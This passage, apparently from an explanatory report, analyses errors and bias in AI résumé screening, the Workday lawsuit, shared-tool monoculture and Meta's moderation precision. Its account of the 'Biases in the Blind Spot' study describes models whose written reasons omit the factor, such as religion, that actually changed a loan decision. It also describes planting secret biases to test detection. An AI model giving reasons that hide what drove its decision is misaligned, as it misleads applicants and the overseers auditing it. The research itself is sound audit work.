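For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the complete résumé an average score of 72. Removing three required qualifications lowered the score to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones to the complete résumé raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted every version every time. Across all the jobs, its shortlist decisions best matched a cutoff of about 53, which is below all three scores. The best-matching cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B was 73.

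If the three qualifications are mandatory, these are missed rejections, and the employer could have prevented them by setting its own cutoff for the score. Roy and colleagues point out that the employer first has to say what a missing requirement means. It might mean excluding the applicant, asking her a question, or having a manager approve an exception. If the employer doesn't specify this, how strictly a requirement is applied depends on how the model interprets it.

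An earlier paper offers weak evidence of the same fault in a stronger form. In *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025), nine models played a recruiter and each judged nine completed personality questionnaires. None of the 81 verdicts was "Not Recommended", and two of the models strongly recommended everyone. But eight of the questionnaires came from language models told to look like ideal candidates, and the ninth held the company's own preferred answers. Nobody had established that any of these "applicants" was unfit, so a perfect recruiter might also have rejected none of them. The two models that strongly recommended everyone are more worrying, because an employer learns nothing about an applicant from a model that gives everyone the same verdict.

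A model that makes little use of the résumé can still look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested whether models could tell a résumé that suited a job from one that didn't. One of them, Grok-fast, gave identical ratings to a human-resources résumé and a fraud-related one for a job in human resources. It had shown no detectable demographic bias in an earlier experiment, as we would expect of a model that largely ignores what the résumé says. An employer that limits group differences but sets no minimum for accuracy would accept it.

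### Order and presentation

Two identical applications can also fare differently depending on the order in which the model sees them. Roy and colleagues showed each pair of résumés in both orders, and all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58 per cent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate likewise did best in last place.

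An employer could run every comparison in both orders and treat a reversed choice as an abstention. This would remove order as a source of arbitrary decisions, but it would send a great many pairs to recruiters.

Wording and layout also affect a model's decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested six model set-ups on the same candidates' evidence, presented in several styles and formats. How well a model identified stronger candidates was a poor predictor of whether its decisions stayed the same when only the presentation changed. If many employers use the same model, an applicant whose layout counts against them may lose out repeatedly (see "Workday").

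### Factors missing from the stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might hope to catch improper reasons by reading it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change models' decisions without appearing in their written reasoning.

In their automated method, one language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might matter, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. For each feature, a model writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without, and the model under test decides on both. If the feature changes acceptances significantly more often in one direction than the other, the researchers examine the flipped decisions. They call the feature unverbalised if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent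 of them.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not mention languages. In lending, Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 points more often when their English seemed proficient and 4.4 points more often when they wrote formally.

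Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model's stated reason for one decision was that the applicant's debts were too high, and for the other that her creditworthiness outweighed them. A lender that copied the model's reasons into its rejection letter would cite her debts and omit the sentence that had changed the decision.

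A decision that depends on religion is a failure because of its cause under the classification used for the bank, even if the total number of errors is within the limit. A decision that depends on formal writing is harder to classify. Formal writing may be a legitimate sign of care or a proxy for education or national origin, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever runs the audit. To check their method, they planted secret biases in a model, and the method found 85 per cent of them. However, it can only find factors that the first model suggests, and the hiring test used a single job description.

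*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system that acts on its own discriminates more than one that only gives a score. It covered 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers changed only the name on each profile, using names that suggested six combinations of race and sex. The models decided directly, reasoned before deciding, simulated a debate between two reviewers, or could request more information.

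The paper's most useful result is a correction for noise in the model's scores, which vary a little even when the same profile is scored twice. If this noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 1.13σ on average, but the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores averages 2.53σ. So the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups will average about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs, even if names have no effect. An earlier draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 and called it substantial disparity. Any employer that limits the gap between its best- and worst-scoring groups needs to make the same correction, or the limit will become stricter with every group added.

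The corrected comparison found unusually wide gaps in two of the 34 combinations of model, field and condition, but the same groups did not consistently score higher across profiles in either one. A separate test shuffled the group labels within each profile to check whether the order of the groups could be due to chance. It found small but consistent differences in four other combinations, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. Despite the small score gap, the model in one of the four advanced 50 per cent of the white men and 65 per cent of the Black women. With only 24 invented profiles, this difference is only a reason to investigate further.

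The differences did not generally grow as the models got more latitude. This is weak evidence about real agents, because each "agent" was a single request with different instructions, and no model searched for anything, contacted anyone or received the information it asked for.

### Chow's rule for deferral

The employer still has to decide when a model should reject, advance or pass an applicant to a person. The lender's threshold allowed only two outcomes. Chow's rule, published in 1970, adds deferral as a third. (The technical literature calls this the "reject option", because the system turns away the case rather than the applicant.)

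Suppose that wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant costs 3, advancing an unqualified one costs 1, and having a person review the application costs 0.5. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for now the reviewer is always right. Write *q* for the probability that an applicant is qualified. The expected costs are

$$\text{reject: } 3q, \qquad \text{advance: } 1-q, \qquad \text{defer: } 0.5.$$

Rejecting is cheaper than deferring when 3*q* < 0.5, which means *q* < 1/6. Advancing is cheaper than deferring when 1 − *q* < 0.5, which means *q* > 1/2. Between one in six and one in two, the employer should defer. Three applicants show how this works:

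| Chance of being qualified | Cost of rejecting | Cost of advancing | Cost of deferring | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Advance |

Without human review, the employer would reject everyone whose chance *q* of being qualified is below one in four, the point where 3*q* = 1 − *q*. Reviewers see some applicants whom the model would otherwise have rejected and some whom it would have advanced. The rule still allows the model to reject all six of the applicants in a group just below the lower cutoff, though one of them is probably qualified.

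In general, if a wrongful rejection costs *W*, a missed rejection *M* and a review *r*, the employer should reject below *r*/*W* and advance above 1 − *r*/*M*. Deferral is worthwhile only if the first cutoff is lower than the second, which requires

$$r<\frac{WM}{W+M}.$$

Here the limit is 0.75. If the employer ignored the applicant's loss and set the cost of a wrongful rejection at 1, the limit would fall to 0.5, which is also the cost of a review, and deferring an applicant to a recruiter would never be worthwhile. Whether recruiters get any borderline cases can therefore depend on whose costs the employer counts.

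Real reviewers also make mistakes, and even a 10 per cent error rate makes human review worth much less than it first appears. If reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants and wrongly advance 10 per cent of unqualified ones, the expected loss from deferring is 0.5 + 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.6 + 0.2*q*. The employer should then defer only when *q* is between 21 and 33 per cent.

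The rule also needs a probability, and a language model's score out of 100 is not one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that exact probabilities are unnecessary, because the system only has to place each applicant on the correct side of each cutoff. Whether her chance is 60 or 90 per cent makes no difference. But the employer still has to find the scores that correspond to probabilities of one in six and one in two, which requires knowing how applicants with those scores turned out.

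### When there is too little evidence

A low probability of being qualified can mean that an applicant has shown she can't do something, or that she hasn't mentioned it. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, separates these cases for automated job interviews. A model labels the evidence in each answer as positive, negative or insufficient on each of three criteria. The system rejects the applicant if the evidence on any criterion is negative, advances her if it is positive on all three, and otherwise defers.

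Alsayed added two safeguards. The first checks that the words the model quotes as evidence appear in the answer. The second compares the decisions on three versions of the same answer, written in different styles, and defers all three unless the decisions match. For comparison, a simpler method scored each criterion from 1 to 4, advanced applicants with an average of at least 3, rejected those at or below 1.5 and deferred the rest.

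The final test used 216 invented answers. The last column below uses the costs from the worked example and counts every disagreement with the reference verdict as an error.

| Method | Decided automatically | Disagreements | Deferred | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only | 154 | 3 | 62 | 34 |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| With quotation check | 195 | 8 | 21 | 24.5 |
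| With quotation and consistency checks | 184 | 7 | 32 | 29 |

The method with the fewest disagreements is the most expensive at these prices because it sends so many answers to a person for review. It becomes the cheapest only if a review costs less than about 0.26. A low error rate on the decisions a system makes itself is therefore not enough to recommend the system.

The consistency check did particularly badly. It deferred 11 more answers, but the system's decisions on ten of them had already matched the reference. In all ten cases, two versions of the answer had led to "advance" and the third to "defer", and the single "defer" overrode the other two results. At the prices above, the extra reviews cost 5.5 and prevented one error costing 1. The check had looked better in an earlier round, where the system's decisions had differed from the reference on 11 of the 26 answers it deferred.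 A real applicant also gives only one answer, so an employer would have to generate the other versions itself.

Models from the same family wrote the answers and prepared most of the reference verdicts, with no independent human judgement. The numbers show how much each safeguard defers, but not which method recognises competent people.

### What constructed résumés can show about hiring

A constructed résumé can prove that a screener is faulty without any data on how people performed at work. For example, a model is faulty if it shortlists an engineer after someone has removed three required qualifications from the résumé, or if it changes its choice when two résumés swap places. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a good score on their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

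Such tests can't tell an employer how many good applicants it turns away. That depends on how many real applicants are close to the cutoff, whereas the test's designer chooses how many test applicants are. The tests also can't show that the requirements are right. If people without SQL can learn it in a fortnight, a model that always notices when it is missing will reject good engineers even though it applies the requirement correctly.

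Records of past hiring do not settle the matter either, because employers have the same selective labels problem as lenders. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used a firm's records, which included offers and hires only for applicants who had been interviewed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) notes that interviewers also act on impressions that no dataset contains. If interviewers held men to a higher standard, the men they hired would tend to outperform hired women with the same résumé, and a model trained on those hires would underrate female applicants.

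Field experiments come closer to real outcomes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes one by Jabarian and Henkel, in which a firm randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Among the 53,660 applications assigned directly to an AI or human interviewer, the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so this is evidence about using AI to gather information, not to reject people.

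*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed a final human interview more often than those chosen from résumés alone. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been chosen. The differences were 17.5 and 20 percentage points, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8, so the larger one could easily be due to chance. Three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Completing it seemed to reflect how keenly someone was looking for a job more than how well they were likely to do, and the pass rates do not account for good candidates who dropped out.

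Like the lender, an employer could count its wrongful rejections only by hiring a random sample of the people its model would reject, and the loss from a bad hire is harder to absorb than the loss from a bad loan. Interviewing the sample instead would cost less, but it would compare the model's decisions with interviewers' opinions rather than with job performance.

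## Workday: rejection by the same tool at many employers

Tests with constructed résumés examine one screener at a time, but the same screener may assess an applicant at dozens of employers. If it misjudges her, one mistake could keep her from getting any of those jobs.

Derek Mobley believes something like this happened to him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. No court has decided whether the software discriminates. So far the judge has ruled only on which claims may go ahead and who may join them.

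### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for at companies that use Workday, and that every company turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

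These allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Judge Rita Lin found a plausible claim of disparate impact (the theory described under "Upstart's loans") for race, age and disability. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

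Lin compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. His record may be enough for a plausible claim, but it is weak statistical evidence. A hundred people would have different work histories, but Mobley's applications all contain the same one. If one tool scored them all, it could have rejected him a hundred times for a single reason unrelated to race, age or disability.

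A long run of rejections is also less unusual than it sounds. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness for a 2024 total of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or an offer for about 7.6 per cent of applications. If every application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. If the chance were 3 per cent, about one in 21 would be.

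### Whether a vendor can be liable

Workday argued that federal discrimination law does not cover it, because it only sells software. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the District Court held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a task to it, such as rejecting applicants.

Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over forty, the company that made the program is not liable, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. If Mobley's allegations are true, Workday's tools do take part in that choice.

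At the hearing, Lin also asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that without vendor liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in such a case.

### The age claim

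In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. It includes only applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI must also have either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

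Members of the collective do not have to show that they were qualified, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. The collective can therefore include people the tool was meant to reject as well as people it rejected wrongfully.

Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. Lin said that a person rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the employer made the final decision. She left open whether "good" or "fair" would count too. Until the parties settle that, nobody can count the tool's adverse decisions. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software during the period, but that figure includes applications to employers that never turned on the AI features.

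### Rulings in 2026

In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the applicants' age claims, Law360 reported.

The June ruling concerned California law. Workday argued that the state's discrimination statute does not apply when someone outside California seeks a job outside California. Lin disagreed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and the state can regulate conduct in California wherever the applicant lives. Workday would also be liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers were liable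 for theirs.

Lin also allowed a disability claim by a woman who has asthma and has survived cancer. The woman alleges that the tools can treat employment gaps for medical leave as a sign of illness. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Like the 2024 order, the June ruling addressed whether the allegations were adequate, not whether they were true.

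### Workday's defence

Workday denies the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. It also says that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

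In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The news site Bot Mutiny summarises its arguments in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026):

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.
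- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

If the last point is correct, about four in five of those employers could not have rejected anyone because of the disputed features, which is a serious problem for the theory that one shared tool caused the rejections. But it doesn't show that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will tend to report rejections from both kinds of employer. A fair test would compare how often similar applicants succeeded at each kind.

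The plaintiffs can't use Workday's own tests to find out. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman and colleagues report. Lin will hear both November disputes on 9 March 2027, so as of December 2026 the court has not decided whether the applicants can continue as a group.

### Ten employers with the same error rate

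Whatever happened to Mobley, shared tools can cause a loss that no single employer's error rate reveals. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one identical tool for similar jobs, it is one in five. Between these extremes, suppose the employers divide a smaller number of independent tools among themselves:

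| Different tools in use | Qualified applicants whom all ten employers reject |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

In every row, each employer's wrongful rejection rate is 20 per cent, and the average qualified applicant gets two wrongful rejections. An auditor who checked the employers one by one would find no difference between the rows.

This also undermines the cost tables used for the bank, which gave every wrongful refusal the same cost. A rejection does little harm to someone nine other employers want to interview, but a great deal to someone no other employer will interview. An employer can't work out how much harm its mistakes do without knowing whether other employers are making the same ones.

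The vendor is better placed to know whether its tool rejects the same person at many employers, but it may not be checking. Workday told the court that its contracts bar it from accessing data about applications, although the District Court noted an exception for court orders.

### Research on shared tools

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when every employer adopts the same algorithm, their hiring decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer. Employers might accept a shared tool rejecting the same person at many companies if it led to better hires, but they can't assume that it will.

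An invented example shows how. Two employers have one job each, and they choose in random order from three applicants worth 10, 6 and 2 to either of them. A good evaluation ranks the three correctly. A bad one overlooks the best applicant and puts her last, leaving the other two in order. Each employer's own recruiters get the ranking right 80 per cent of the time, and a shared tool gets it right 95 per cent of the time. Each employer can expect a hire worth:

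| | Other employer uses recruiters | Other employer uses the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses recruiters | 7.84 | 7.66 |
| Uses the tool | 8.26 | 7.80 |

Each employer does better with the tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 7.80, although both would have got 7.84 by keeping their recruiters. Both employers overlook the best applicant 5 per cent of the time with the shared tool, compared with 4 per cent with separate recruiters, who would both have to make the mistake independently.

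The ten-employer table doesn't account for the limited number of jobs. If thirty people apply for ten jobs, twenty will go without one whether or not the employers share a tool, though sharing may change which twenty. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model this competition in a large market. They find that a shared evaluation generally leads employers to select applicants they value less. But it gives more applicants their first choice, probably because someone who scores well does so everywhere and can choose among the offers. It also reduces the advantage of applying to many employers, because each extra application no longer brings a new chance of an error in the applicant's favor.

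Real mistakes fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measures where they fall by dividing the share of people who get a bad outcome from every system by the share that independent mistakes would produce. For two employers sharing one tool in the example above, the ratio is 20 per cent divided by 4 per cent, or 5. In experiments on standard fairness datasets, training different models on the same data reliably raised the ratio, generally more for individuals than for demographic groups. Building several systems on one general-purpose model had mixed results, which depended on how the developers adapted it.

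An employer therefore cannot avoid the problem just by buying from a different vendor. Going back to recruiters may not avoid it either, since recruiters can share prejudices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether sharing an algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. Whether it does probably depends on what the tool replaces. One in ten million is the right comparison only if the employers would otherwise have made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely.

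### Rejections that depend on the training sample

Some of the mistakes that a shared tool repeats are arbitrary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models in the same way on different random samples of the COMPAS data on rearrest. All 100 made the same prediction about one person but split evenly on another, whose result therefore depended on which sample the developer used.

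Cooper and colleagues call the chance that two such models agree about a person "self-consistency". If *B* models divide into *B*₀ that predict one outcome and *B*₁ that predict the other, it is

$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

With 101 models, the score is 1 if all of them give the same prediction, about 0.70 if they split 83 to 18, and about 0.50 if they split 51 to 50. When the researchers trained 101 models of a more flexible type on the COMPAS data, about half of the people scored below 0.7, which means that at least 19 models gave the minority prediction for each of them. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. On an income dataset, most people scored above 0.9, but the predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

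All 101 models can agree about someone and still be wrong, so self-consistency does not establish accuracy. The outcome in COMPAS is also hard to predict, so a tool that checks résumés for listed skills might be much more stable. But an employer cannot tell from a single model's error rate which rejections would have been reversed if the model had been trained on a different sample.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection is usually not a moral problem, because an employer that chooses badly mainly hurts itself and the applicants it rejects can try elsewhere. They think it becomes one when the same algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) likewise describes repeated rejection as a bottleneck that can close off many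 paths at once.

The probabilities support treating the two situations differently. If ten employers each train their own model on a separate sample, an applicant whom half of such models would reject has a one in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. If the employers share one model, her chance is one in two.

Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and abstaining when the models disagree too much. This makes each decision less dependent on one training sample, but ten employers that share the combined model will still reject the same people. Choosing at random among near-equal candidates would make the employers' decisions independent (see "Donor kidneys").

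### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit in American hiring detects neither problem. In 1978 federal agencies adopted guidelines for comparing the rates at which an employer selects people of different races, sexes and ethnic groups. If one group's rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose 300 white people and 100 Black people apply for jobs, and a screening tool advances 150 of the white applicants and 38 of the Black applicants. The rates are 50 and 38 per cent, so the rate for Black applicants is 76 per cent of the rate for white applicants, which is below the 80 per cent limit. If the tool advanced 40 Black applicants, the ratio would be exactly 80 per cent and the employer would meet the limit.

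The four-fifths rule compares selection rates rather than rejection rates, so it is lenient when a tool advances most people. If a tool rejects 2 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, it selects 98 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second. The ratio of those selection rates is 82 per cent, above the rule's 80 per cent threshold, even though the tool rejects the second group ten times as often.

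Suppose that a tool advances 40 per cent of every group, so its ratio is 100 per cent. If ten employers share it, 60 per cent of applicants are rejected by all ten, compared with 0.6 per cent if the employers' decisions are independent. The ratio is the same in both cases. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would also have an average ratio of 100 per cent.

Courts do not have to follow the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on very few people. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, so they set no limit for the collective suing Workday. Federal agencies are also reluctant to bring such cases since the April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. But Congress wrote that liability into Title VII, the main employment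 discrimination statute, in 1991, so an agency cannot abolish it in employment as the CFPB tried to do for credit, and applicants can still bring their own cases.

To detect repeated rejection, someone would have to link each person's applications across employers, which requires the vendor's records and the customers' permission. Arbitrariness is easier to test. A vendor could retrain its model on fresh samples, score the same applicants again and count how many results change, without knowing anyone's race or how anyone performed at work.

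## Content removal at Meta: setting and checking a limit on wrongful removals

Unlike an employer that has rejected an applicant, a social media company can later check whether its decision was right by comparing the removed post with its own rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks samples of its removals this way and began publishing the results in 2025. In this section, a wrongful removal is the removal of a post that did not break Meta's rules, and a missed violation is a post that broke them but stayed up.

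### The January 2025 change

Until January 2025, Meta's automated filters looked for every kind of rule violation. That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced they would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported a post. It would also require much higher confidence before a filter removed anything. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff" and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

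Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day. Excluding its action against large spam attacks, Meta estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of these removals may have been mistakes. It then switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information to work with and raised their thresholds for removal. In some cases it also began requiring several layers of review before removing an item.

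Meta reported the results in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Period | Result |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since the previous quarter |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began, on a weekly basis |
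| Third quarter of 2025 | Worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Mistake rate steady, except that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Worldwide precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The rows don't form a single series because the first two give the number of mistakes in the United States, while the later ones mostly give the share of removals worldwide that were correct. The shares also don't show how many people the mistakes affect. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day combined.

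Meta's reviewers label a sample of removed posts to estimate precision. Two people may check the same post, with a third settling any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The measure covers most, but not yet all, enforcement against content.

A worldwide average mostly reflects the types of content Meta removes most often. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92 per cent precision and 8 million posts for violence with 60 per cent precision. Overall precision would be 91 per cent, even though two in five of the removals for violence were wrong. Meta estimates precision separately for each type of violation when it counts mistakes, but a limit on the overall figure would not protect someone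 whose post about a war resembles a threat.

### What a higher threshold does by itself

Meta can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if the same share of removals is wrong. According to Particle.news' *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, Meta's removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the next. If the share of wrongful removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by a third. For mistakes to halve, that share would also have to fall by a quarter, for example from 16 to 12 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because Meta claimed to have halved mistakes in the United States alone. Much of the fall in removals was also in spam, where they dropped from 730 million to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

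Precision can rise without better judgement too. Suppose a filter picks out a thousand posts and gives each a calibrated probability of breaking the rules:

| Probability of a violation | Posts | Break the rules | Follow the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The platform first removes all of them, then raises the threshold twice:

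| Threshold for removal | Wrongful removals | Precision | Violations left up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 190 | 81% | 0 |
| 70% | 90 | 89% | 100 |
| 95% | 30 | 95% | 240 |

Wrongful removals fall by more than half at the first step and by 84 per cent overall, although the filter is no better at telling the posts apart. Meta's 2025 results could have come about in much the same way. Meta says it also improved some of its classifiers, and it may well have, but we can't tell this from a fall in mistakes without a count of missed violations. Only a better filter or more human review can reduce wrongful removals without leaving more violations up.

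Meta has since claimed an improvement of that kind. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests, newer AI systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. If human reviewers removed 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, such a system would correctly remove 99 and wrongly remove about 9, raising precision from 90 to 92 per cent. These figures are averages, however, and Meta employees told the same newspaper that the systems often remove posts they shouldn't because they miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

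### Evidence on missed violations

Meta's main measure of what it misses is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. It reports that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation after the change. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
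| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence also rose in the second quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed that rise to its changes to reduce wrongful removals. But the threefold rise over the whole period is not a reliable estimate of how much those changes increased prevalence, because the labelling changed partway through, and Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

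The rules changed in January 2025 as well. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's stable figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the new policies affect how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If Meta stops counting an insult as a violation, leaving it up no longer adds to prevalence, and removing it would count as a mistake.

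The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, found a much larger difference when it analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The Center used an AI classifier to identify comments that would break Meta's policies. Meta disputes the conclusions and says its own reports show no rise in hateful conduct across 2025 (Particle.news' *Meta Moderation Rollback Linked to Surge in Threats Against US Lawmakers*).

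Both could be right about what they measured, since comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. The study is weaker evidence about what caused the increase, because Meta also began showing people more political content. The researchers mention this as a factor, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. A new president also took office between the two periods.

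A case from September 2026 shows how waiting for user reports can fail. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, ordered Facebook to remove an apparently AI-generated video showing a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees. The Board found in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that the video contained hate speech. The councillor and one other person had reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". One video can't show how often this happens, but if Meta acts on less severe violations only after a report, the number it misses depends heavily on whether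 anyone looks at the reports.

### Separate caps on the two errors

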